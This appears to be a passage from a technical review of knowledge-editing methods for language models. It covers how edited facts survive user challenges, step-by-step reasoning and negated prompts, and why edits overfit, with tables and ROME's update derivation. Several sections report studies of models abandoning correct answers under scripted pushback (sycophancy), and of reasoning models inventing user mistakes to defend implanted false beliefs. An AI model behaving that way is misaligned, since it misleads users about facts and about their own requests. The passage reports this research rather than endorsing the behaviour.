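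It is unclear whether a model is more likely to keep an answer once it has stated it. On Llama, ROME with evidence did better when the challenge came alone (1.21) than when it followed the model's own answer (0.65). FT-M with evidence showed the opposite pattern on Mistral, scoring 0.65 when the challenge came alone and 1.01 when it followed the model's answer. The conversations covered only a sample of the edits, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

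The paper suggests two causes for the decline. The edits are made from single questions that nobody disputes, so a hostile conversation is unlike anything used to make them, and language models also tend to agree with insistent users. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it doesn't include a test where the user challenges an unedited model's true answers with an equally confident falsehood. The user also rewords an assertion without arguing for it, so the debates in *Believe It or Not* are closer to real persuasion.

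### How much of the loss is deference to users?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, also affects correct answers that nobody has edited. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions with four styles of scripted pushback. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. The same pushback corrected only about 13% of wrong answers.

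Deference at these rates could explain much of the drop in edited models' success under doubt prompts. On CounterFact, those prompts lowered ROME's success on Llama-2-7B by 83 points from its score on the direct prompt, and MEMIT's on the 13B model by 27. If edited models switched answers as often as these small unedited ones, deference would explain about half of ROME's loss and all of MEMIT's. The comparison is crude because the models, questions and challenges all differ, and the prompt that includes an apology written as if by the model probably causes more switching than ordinary pushback does.

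Looking at which answer the model switches to is a better way to separate deference from recall. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) varied the user's follow-up to unedited models. The user might ask again, agree, object without offering an alternative, or name a right or wrong answer. Objections without an alternative unsettled correct answers but did not lead the models to any particular replacement. When the user named an answer, the models moved toward it whether it was right or wrong.

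Tran then took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

An edited model that gives the old answer after the user has named it is therefore doing what unedited models do with almost any plausible suggestion. Reversion after a prompt that only expresses doubt would be stronger evidence that the old fact survived the edit, because unedited models rarely reach a particular answer that way. Neither study of doubt prompts reports how often this happens. Ma and colleagues pool the results from the two prompts, and none of their reversion rates exceeds 50%. If they tested each edit with both prompts, half the trials named the old answer, and those trials could account for every reversion.

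The separate scores from Cao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often bare doubt brings back the old fact. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, the new answer survived the named objection in 41% of cases, so at most 59% of replies reverted, assuming that no reply counted as both. If both kinds of prompt had equal weight, those replies would contribute about 30 points to the combined rate of 40.7% that Ma and colleagues measured. The remaining 11 points would require reversion in about 22% of the bare-doubt cases. The same calculation for MEMIT also leaves 11 points. This hints that bare doubt does sometimes bring back the old fact, but the two studies used different samples and possibly different versions of Llama 2, so the estimate could easily be wrong.

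*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between giving up correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much an unedited model may write before it answers. If the model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can be useful feedback. Huang and colleagues allowed only a yes or no, and Ma and colleagues judged only the first sentence of a reply, so both tests may have measured the models when they were most likely to defer. But more room would not necessarily protect a false edit, since the model could reason its way back to the original answer. A model that returns from Russian to Persian in this way has corrected itself, though an editing benchmark counts this as a failure.

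### When a challenge fails to recover the truth

Models do not always defer to a correction in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal state of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, so that they answered as if the user had asked for something else. A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would write one about a quark. Even when the user's message included a warning that named the true topic, four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters wrote only about that topic in just 3% of replies.

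In a comparison on a 7B model, where the user really had asked for the other topic in writing, the same warning redirected the model in six of eight cases, so the models were not simply ignoring corrections. With the false memory in place, that model sometimes explained the conflict by inventing a mistake or a change of mind on the user's part.

Ou also tested three other false memories, such as an instruction to write in French, by challenging the 7B model after it replied. Asking "Are you sure that's what I asked?" failed every time, and the model defended its version of the request. Only a correction that stated the true request restored the right output. Even then, the model's reasoning treated the correction as a change of mind and kept the false memory. There was only one reply for each combination, so the results illustrate this behavior but don't measure how often it occurs.

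This is nearly the opposite of what happened with edited facts in Llama 2, where doubt alone often dislodged the new answer. The two cases differ in important ways, since Ou changed a temporary memory of a request instead of a stored fact, and used models trained to reason. Users are also the authority on what they want, so a model should comply with a specific correction to their request whatever it remembers. Its compliance is therefore poor evidence that it has recovered the true memory.

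## Does step-by-step reasoning recover the old fact?

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers recalls more facts than one that answers at once. After a fact is edited, some of these extra facts may imply the old answer. But the model may also write down the new fact, and later steps can then read it from the text instead of recalling it.

Suppose an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, and the model outputs "Ilvermorny" when asked directly. If it reasons first, it may generate the statements that Harry is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, then conclude that he went to Hogwarts. Each step looks correct because the edit changed neither of the first two facts.

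In an example from *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), step-by-step reasoning can instead help the model use the new fact. An edit changes the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom, and the question asks for the capital of the country he was a citizen of. A model that answers at once may still say "Washington D.C." If it first writes that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom, it only has to recall that country's capital, London, which the edit did not change.

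### Deducing the old fact from its neighbours

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) measured how much the facts related to an edited fact still reveal the old answer. The method starts with a fact the unedited model knows, such as which school Harry Potter attends, and has the model explain its answer step by step. The model splits the explanation into single facts, and human reviewers remove errors and add facts the model missed. Each new fact starts another round, which builds up a network of facts. Paths of up to five facts from the subject to the old answer are then turned into chains of separate questions, such as which house Harry belongs to and which school that house is part of.

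The benchmark has 1,406 chains, 100 of them about Harry Potter. It probably covers only 24 edits, since it has 24 one-question chains and every efficacy score is a multiple of 1/24.

For a chain $i$ with $n_i$ questions, let $R_i$ be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the expected answer to each question, and $R'_i$ the same product after the edit. Indirect fact recovery (IFR) is a weighted average of the ratio between them, in which short chains count for more:

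$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

Suppose the unedited model always gives the expected answers. The edited model answers "Hogwarts" to the direct question in one response out of five, a ratio of 0.2. On the two-question chain, it always outputs Gryffindor first and then Hogwarts four times out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The IFR for these two chains is $(0.2 + 0.71 \times 0.8)/(1 + 0.71)$, or about 0.45, where zero would mean the edit had broken every chain.

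After AlphaEdit made the Harry Potter edit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy was perfect, but 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. IFR was 0.20 for the direct question, 0.81 for chains of two questions, 0.74 for three, 0.48 for four and 0.40 for five. Long chains score lower partly because the link scores are multiplied, so a low score for one link lowers the result. The paper reports an overall score of 0.78, but the scores by length give about 0.63 if every chain is included.

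The next table shows the full benchmark. Preservation is the average before-and-after ratio for facts in the network about subjects other than the edited one. RECT and PRUNE are editing methods that limit how much the weights change.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, IFR | Llama-3-8B, preservation | Qwen2.5-7B, IFR | Qwen2.5-7B, preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
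| MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| RECT | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| PRUNE | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

ROME makes the old fact hardest to deduce, but it also damages related facts the most. The two scores partly measure the same thing. For example, the fact that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts counts towards preservation because its subject isn't Harry, but keeping it also lets the model deduce Harry's old school from his house. To do well on both scores, an editor would have to change Harry's house along with his school, and none of these five is designed to make such follow-on edits.

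The test also doesn't show how often a model would make the deduction on its own, because the benchmark supplies the chain and asks the questions one at a time. A high IFR means only that the model still has the facts needed to recover the old answer.

### Evidence that writing the steps helps

Yao and colleagues explain why a model can miss an edit when it doesn't write out its reasoning. When a model answers the Mathews question in one go, it works out the country in its early layers and the capital in later ones. ROME and MEMIT change early layers. If the edited fact is the second in the chain, the model looks it up after the edited layers and finds the old version. If the model writes down the first step, it processes the second as a new question, starting again from the early layers. It can also refer back to each written step later.

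This part of *CaKE* argues from earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, but the paper's other results are consistent with the argument. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 86.8% of the individual steps correctly but only 17.6% of the chained questions. A wrong answer to a chained question is weak evidence that the old fact has returned. On the Mathews question, for example, the model edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow" and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered "Birmingham".

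*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of written reasoning steps. The experiment used LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model of 68.5 billion parameters that looks up a stored vector for each short run of tokens it reads. The paper's editor changes only those vectors. The researchers applied the edits from 3,000 cases in batches of 100, then asked questions that chain two, three or four facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, and MoEEdit is a locate-then-edit method for models that divide their MLPs into many smaller ones.

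| Editor | Two facts, direct | Two facts, steps | Three facts, direct | Three facts, steps | Four facts, direct | Four facts, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit | 9.5 | 36.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.9 | 12.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| FT-L | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| MoEEdit | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

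With EngramEdit, reasoning roughly quadruples the score on two-fact questions. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out a subject's name triggers the edited vectors for that name. But naming the subject again is evidently not enough to bring up the new fact. MoEEdit also ties its edits to the subject's name, and its score fell almost to zero with written steps, although it had reached 99.1% efficacy on CounterFact by the comparison rule.

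Some of these failures may be unrelated to the old fact. The model had 128 tokens for its reasoning and had to finish with a line labelled "Answer:", which the test compared with the accepted answers. A model that ran out of tokens or didn't follow the format would score zero whatever it had recalled. The paper doesn't break down the wrong answers, so the table shows when reasoning makes an edit usable but not how often it leads back to the old answer.

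### When a supplied fact disrupts the plan

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* that in-context editing can disrupt a model's written reasoning. This is surprising because the method puts the new fact into the text from the start, so it ought to gain the most from such reasoning.

The study tested MEMIT and three in-context methods on 300 chained questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One question asks for the occupation of the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters*. The plan of finding the author, then the spouse, then the occupation should stay the same even if an edit gives the author a different spouse. GPT-4o-mini listed the relation used at each step before and after editing, and the study scored how closely the two lists matched in meaning. Identical plans would score 1, but no method scored above 0.65,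 and MEMIT scored lowest. In some of the study's examples, the model interrupted its reasoning to resolve the conflict between the supplied fact and its own memory.

The score probably exaggerates the disruption. It compares steps by position, so one extra remark at the start misaligns every later step, even if the model then completes the original plan. It also doesn't record which answer the model reaches after a digression. A model that stops to weigh the supplied fact against its memory may return to the old answer or settle on the new one.

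### Models that are trained to reason

*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) described the effectiveness of editing in reasoning models as largely underexplored. The traces these models write before answering are useful evidence because they can show a model mentioning the edited fact and then rejecting it.

In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning traces from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one case, the image shows the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, and the edit changes the institution to Brasenose College, Oxford. The trace identifies the building as UNAM's and explicitly rejects the edit. Such traces typically describe the image, note that the edit contradicts it, and then follow the image.

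The table shows success rates for single edits, tested with a different photograph of the same subject. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer and a judge model rates its reasoning as relying on the edit. Vision-R1 is the only one of the three models trained to write reasoning traces.

| Model | IKE, image compatible | IKE, image contradicts edit | LoRA, image compatible | LoRA, image contradicts edit |
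|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7 | 6.1 | 92.4 | 86.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2 | 10.8 | 73.4 | 43.2 |

Huang, Wang and colleagues compare LLaVA with Vision-R1 and conclude that the losses are specific to models that can reason against an edit. Results for Qwen2.5-VL weaken that conclusion, because it was not trained to reason this way and still followed IKE's edits less often than Vision-R1 did, even when the image was compatible. The LoRA results fit their account better, since a contradicting image lowered Vision-R1's score by 30 points and the other two models' scores by between five and six. But LoRA also broke the format of Vision-R1's reasoning in every output, so it is hard to attribute that drop to the model considering the edit and rejecting it.

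An image also gives the model new evidence for the old answer, as a contradicting passage in the prompt would. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, ran a text-only test in which only the model's own memory could contradict the edit. They edited Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with all of a dataset's facts at once. One dataset, MQuAKE-CF, contains false and often implausible edits, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. Another, FictBio, contains plausible changes, such as a new chief executive, with invented people as the new answers. The table shows efficacy in percent when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. "Distillation" here means training the model to reproduce, without a background story about the edit, the answers it gives when that story is in its prompt.

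| Editor | FictBio, direct | FictBio, reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, direct | MQuAKE-CF, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 96.5 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Distillation, answers only | 100 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

These questions test the edited fact directly, so difficulty in chaining facts together doesn't explain the losses. General damage to the model's reasoning is also an unlikely cause, because with ROME, accuracy on neighbouring facts in FictBio rose from 76.3% to 88.6% when the model reasoned. It also rose with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Reasoning helped these models recall what they had learned in training, while most of the edits disappeared. The wrong answers were probably the old facts, though the scores don't record them.

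Gao and colleagues also give an example of a reversion inside a trace. The model first produces the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then labels it "fictional", reverts to its earlier knowledge and gives the wrong answer. They attribute such cases to implausible edits, whose conflict with earlier knowledge becomes explicit once the model starts to reason. The distilled model's results support this. With reasoning, its score fell by 24 points on the implausible edits in MQuAKE-CF but by only two on the plausible ones in FictBio, and training on reasoning traces as well as answers removed nearly all of the larger loss. The results for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't fit the explanation, because with reasoning these methods did even worse on the plausible edits than on the implausible ones.

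Fine-tuning is the other exception. Its edits conflicted with the model's earlier knowledge as much as any other method's did, yet they survived reasoning almost intact. A model fine-tuned on short answers may stop reasoning properly and just repeat what it was trained to say. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model answered only 27.1% of chained MQuAKE-CF questions correctly, so it made little use of the new facts it could recite.

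Longer reasoning traces may make a model more likely to return to the old fact. Gao and colleagues also trained models on the answers to chained questions that depend on the edit. On such questions in MQuAKE-CF, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 89.0% to 43.6%. It lowered accuracy only from 84.8% to 78.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, which writes shorter traces and has no special training in reasoning. The two models also differ in size and earlier training, so a better test would vary how long a single edited model may reason and count how often it gives the old answer at each length.

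## Why do edited models repeat the new answer where it is wrong?

An edited model can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving the new answer to questions that have a different correct answer. After the Tim Cook edit, it might answer "Amazon" when asked where Cook was born, or complete "Tim Cook does not work for" with "Amazon". *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls this edit overfitting and defines it as a raised probability of the new answer on questions that mention or imply the edited subject or relation, even when the correct answer is unrelated to the new one. Tests that only reword the question or put text before it miss this problem because the new answer is always correct.

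### Four kinds of question with a different answer

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called EVOKE, which contains 1,489 edits. One changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. Four kinds of question then check whether "Philadelphia" turns up where it shouldn't:

- a different question about the same subject, such as Hughes's profession (musician)
- the same question about a different subject, such as where Max Mosley is from (London)
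- a chained question, such as which famous food people associate with Hughes's home city (cheesesteaks)
- a distracting prefix, which states that Hughes is from Philadelphia and then asks about Mosley (London)

The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each model gave to the new answer on these questions. It should be close to zero.

| Question | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, ROME | GPT-J, MEMIT | Llama-2-7B, unedited | Llama-2-7B, ROME | Llama-2-7B, MEMIT |
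|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different question | 0.6 | 54.2 | 33.5 | 0.7 | 21.8 | 39.1 |
| Same question, different subject | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Chained question | 0.3 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 21.7 | 30.5 |
| Distracting prefix | 4.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 16.4 | 22.8 | 40.8 |

ROME and MEMIT mainly tie the new answer to the subject's name. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the correct answer was more probable than the new one. For other questions about the edited subject, that share fell on GPT-J from 80.4% before editing to 6.8% after ROME and 17.7% after MEMIT. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 97.4% to 45.6% and 23.4%. It hardly changed for questions about other subjects, which are the only ones included in CounterFact's specificity score. An editor can therefore score well even if the model now connects everything about Hughes with Philadelphia.

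Fine-tuning also ties the new answer to the relation. On GPT-J, it raised the new answer's probability for other subjects from 0.3% to 56.5%.

The results for chained questions are more mixed. On GPT-J, ROME raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the model made some use of the new fact. But the probability of repeating the new answer, such as "Philadelphia" for a question about food, reached 41.0%. The probability of the answer that was correct before the edit fell to 3.7%, so the model was much more likely to wrongly repeat the new answer than to give the old one.

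Copying explains part of the result for the distracting prefix, because the prefix contains the new answer. Even the unedited Llama model gave that answer a probability of 16.4%, and ROME added only about six percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers reduces overfitting. Part of their evidence is that MEMIT overfits less than ROME on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. On Llama-2-7B, however, MEMIT overfits more than ROME.

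### How the optimization inflates the new answer's probability

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities of edited facts with those of facts the models had learned in training. They used 1,000 CounterFact facts and made one edit at a time. EMMET uses the same objective as ROME but can also make edits in batches. The table shows average probabilities in percent.

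| Model | Learned facts | EMMET | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39 | 98 | 98 | 65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 92 | 84 | 75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 99 | 75 | 77 |

Gupta and colleagues write that edited facts reach a probability of 98% to 99%, but this is true of only three of the nine combinations. Every editor still gives edited facts a much higher probability than learned facts have. An unedited model gives its answer a lower probability partly because a sentence can continue correctly in many ways. For example, "Tim Cook works for" might continue with "the" or "a" as well as "Apple". An edit that puts 98% on one word suppresses these harmless continuations too.

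The inflation comes from the way these editors calculate the value for a new fact. They use gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss. ROME's loss for a candidate value $z$ is:

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) + \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P_z(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the edit prompt and $x_j$ is one of $N$ random prefixes. The first term falls as "Amazon" becomes more probable after "Tim Cook works for". Once its probability passes 0.5, "Amazon" must be the model's top choice, and raising the probability further cannot change that. But going from 0.5 to 0.98 still reduces the term from 0.69 to 0.02, so minimizing the term still pushes the probability higher.

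The second term, with weight $\omega$, penalizes changes in what the model predicts after a single neutral prompt $p'$, "Tim Cook is a". Neither term covers Cook's birthplace or the prompt "Tim Cook does not work for", so the loss does not penalize a value that also produces "Amazon" in those cases.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the optimization as soon as the new answer was the top choice after every prefix, EMMET's probabilities dropped to between 47% and 61%, close to those of learned facts. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompts that MEMIT optimizes on. Adding paraphrases of the edit, which strengthens the link between the subject and the new answer, made every score worse except the one for paraphrases. Adding other facts about the same subject, which helps to limit that link by including different answers, reduced overfitting on all four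 kinds of question.

Repeated editing may add to the problem. After 10,000 sequential MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the norms of the edited matrices had grown to more than ten times their original size. The edited layers then accounted for about 85% of the combined length of the vectors that all layers add to the residual stream. With so large a share, a few layers can override the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues connect this growth with the loss of general ability but did not test whether it also makes the model repeat new answers.

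### Too much attention to the edited subject

The information stored at the subject's name can cause a wrong answer only if attention carries it to the end of the prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found that models pay too much attention to edited subjects, which they call attention drift. They made one edit at a time from a set of 1,683 facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". They used GPT-4 to help remove questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change, such as a person's birthplace after an edit to their citizenship.

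The table shows how often, in percent, the correct answer was more probable than the new one.

| Model and editor | Same subject, different question | Same question, different subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 11.9 | 80.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 92.7 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 29.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 17.4 | 82.5 |

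This matches the pattern in EVOKE on a newer model. Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause in GPT-J by copying internal vectors from the ROME-edited model into the unedited one. They used prompts that state the new fact and then ask about another subject. The full edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.3 percentage points on average. Copying only the attention output from six middle or upper layers lowered it by up to 3.7 points.

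The new answer also tended to be more probable when attention from the last token of the prompt to the edited subject was stronger. The correlation was 0.55 on prompts with a distracting prefix and 0.53 on other questions about the subject. To check the role of attention more directly, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original attention weights restored in ten consecutive layers. This cut the new answer's probability by 54% on one of the two tests and by 90% on the other. Restoring only the weight between the last token of the prompt and the last token of the subject had nearly the same effect.

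A further experiment indicates why editing draws attention to the subject. In 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues prevented ROME's optimizer from using changes in attention weights. About half the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. Among the other, harder half, efficacy fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. With a distracting prefix, the correct answer beat the new one in about 40% of cases for the easy edits and 38% for the hard ones, up from 16% and 9% with ordinary ROME.

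So optimization seems to make the subject's vector attract attention as a shortcut, especially when a fact is hard to insert. This cannot be the only cause, because the unedited model scored about 55% on the same prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which would make the correct answer easier to displace.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

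In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models take account of negation. They used nine locate-then-edit methods to make 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They inserted each fact in plain form ("is English") or negated form ("is not English"), then tested it with a plain prompt ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is") or a negated one (ending in "is not").

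The table shows how often MEMIT-edited models gave exactly the new answer, in percent. High scores are good only when the edit and the prompt have the same form. Wiki-CounterFact consists of false edits about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages.

| Model and dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
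| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 |

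The other editors do no better on CounterFact. Llama gave the new answer to between 66.9% and 76.7% of negated prompts, depending on which of the nine editors was used. The lowest figure came from MEMIT combined with the training remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, so reducing overfitting on EVOKE does little to prevent errors on negated prompts.

A transformer processes each word without access to the words after it, which helps to explain these results. In the Darrieux example, the editor changes what the model retrieves at "Darrieux", before "is" or "is not" appears. The edited matrix therefore returns the same value in both cases, a value optimized to produce "English". Only later steps of the calculation can account for "not".

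### Recognizing the new fact as true

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements true. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. An edit that only makes "English" more probable does little to help when the right output is "true".

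These scores are hard to interpret because every test statement should count as true after the edit, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks. For example, Qwen edited with EMMET gave the new answer to only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but judged 74.1% of the statements true. A fair test would also include statements of the old fact, which the model should now judge false.

The scoring rule also lowers the results. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that a model labeled true both before and after editing, but kept those it labeled true before and false after. Qwen's drop on CounterFact is probably too large for this rule to explain, but the exact figure of 37.3% is unreliable.

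### Is the failure universal?

In Liu and colleagues' tables, edited models wrongly repeat the new answer to negated prompts much less often on Wiki-CounterFact than on the other three datasets. Across the nine editors, edited Llama models gave the new answer to between 4.2% and 8.2% of Wiki-CounterFact's negated prompts, and edited Qwen models to between 2.2% and 14.8%. Weaker edits are not enough to explain these low rates, since Llama edited with MEMIT still gave the new answer to 77.5% of the plain prompts. The results don't fit the paper's conclusion that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets when the prompt contains a negation, or its description of these errors as more common on Wiki-CounterFact.

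A score of 6.2% does not prove that the model understood the negation, either. The new answer was still more probable than the old one on 80.3% of the same prompts. The model usually wrote something else, but Liu and colleagues do not report what it wrote. It may have named a sensible alternative, or the word "not" may have led it into a different kind of phrase.

The more basic problem is that they did not test the unedited models with negated prompts. Language models have long had trouble with negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze found that early models hardly distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when filling in the next word.

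Newer models still make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that unedited models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

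Those rates are close to what Liu and colleagues found for edited facts. On CounterFact, MEMIT scored 98.2% on plain prompts and 69.4% on negated ones, a ratio of about 71%. The ratio is 91% for zsRE, 62% for MQuAKE and 8% for Wiki-CounterFact. On two sets of factual questions, the unedited Llama 3.1 model repeated its answer in 57% and 87% of cases. The comparison is rough because the studies used different versions of Llama, different wording and different scoring. It does show that a high score on negated prompts doesn't by itself mean an edited fact is worse than a learned one.

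There are still reasons to expect editing to make negation harder for models to handle. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, and editing inflates confidence. In Gemma 3-12B, they also found that negation works partly by reducing attention to the subject. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. Edits instead increase attention to the subject. No study appears to have compared edited and learned facts under negation in the same model.

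*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 negated facts into models. The edited models became slightly better at detecting false claims in negated text, but they still had basic difficulty with negation.

The stronger evidence from Liu and colleagues comes from testing negated edits with plain prompts, because the model does not have to process a negation when it answers. An edit saying that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English should leave the answer "French" unchanged. Before editing, Llama-3-8B rated the new answer above the old one for only 9.4% of the facts that Wang and colleagues used. After negated MEMIT edits, it gave the answer that the edit had ruled out on 81.5% of CounterFact prompts, and even on Wiki-CounterFact the figure was 43.6%. The model's poor handling of negation probably contributes during the edit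 itself, since a value that produces "English" after "is not" will also tend to produce it after "is".

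## Why do weight edits fail outside the prompts used to compute them?

The value that ROME writes for Tim Cook helps explain why the edited model outputs "Amazon" where it is wrong. The key, which ROME computes from a few dozen short texts, helps explain why the model also fails to output "Amazon" where it is right. A prompt with a different key receives a different amount of the change, usually less, and this amount can be calculated exactly from the update formula.

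### How ROME calculates an edit

Meng and colleagues first have the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens and place the subject's name after each one. At a chosen layer, they record the vector that enters the edited matrix at the last token of the name ("Cook"). The average of these vectors is the key:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a random text and $s$ is the subject. The formula doesn't include the relation, so the key represents Tim Cook in general. Gradient descent then finds the value $v_*$, an output at that position that makes "Amazon" probable after the edit prompt.

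The last step changes the matrix $W$. The new matrix $\hat W$ has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ while changing what $W$ returns for other keys as little as possible. Nobody has a list of those other keys, so ROME summarizes them in a matrix $C$, the average of $kk^\top$ over keys collected from Wikipedia text. Minimizing the disturbance under the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the update is:

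$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the intended change. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how strongly any given key triggers it.

### What another prompt receives

Suppose a different prompt produces the key $k$. Multiplying it by the edited matrix gives:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

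The ratio $\alpha$ is the share of the intended change that reaches the new prompt. When $\alpha$ is 1, the whole change reaches it, and when $\alpha$ is 0, the matrix returns the same output as before the edit. It can also be negative or greater than 1. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for prompts in another language.

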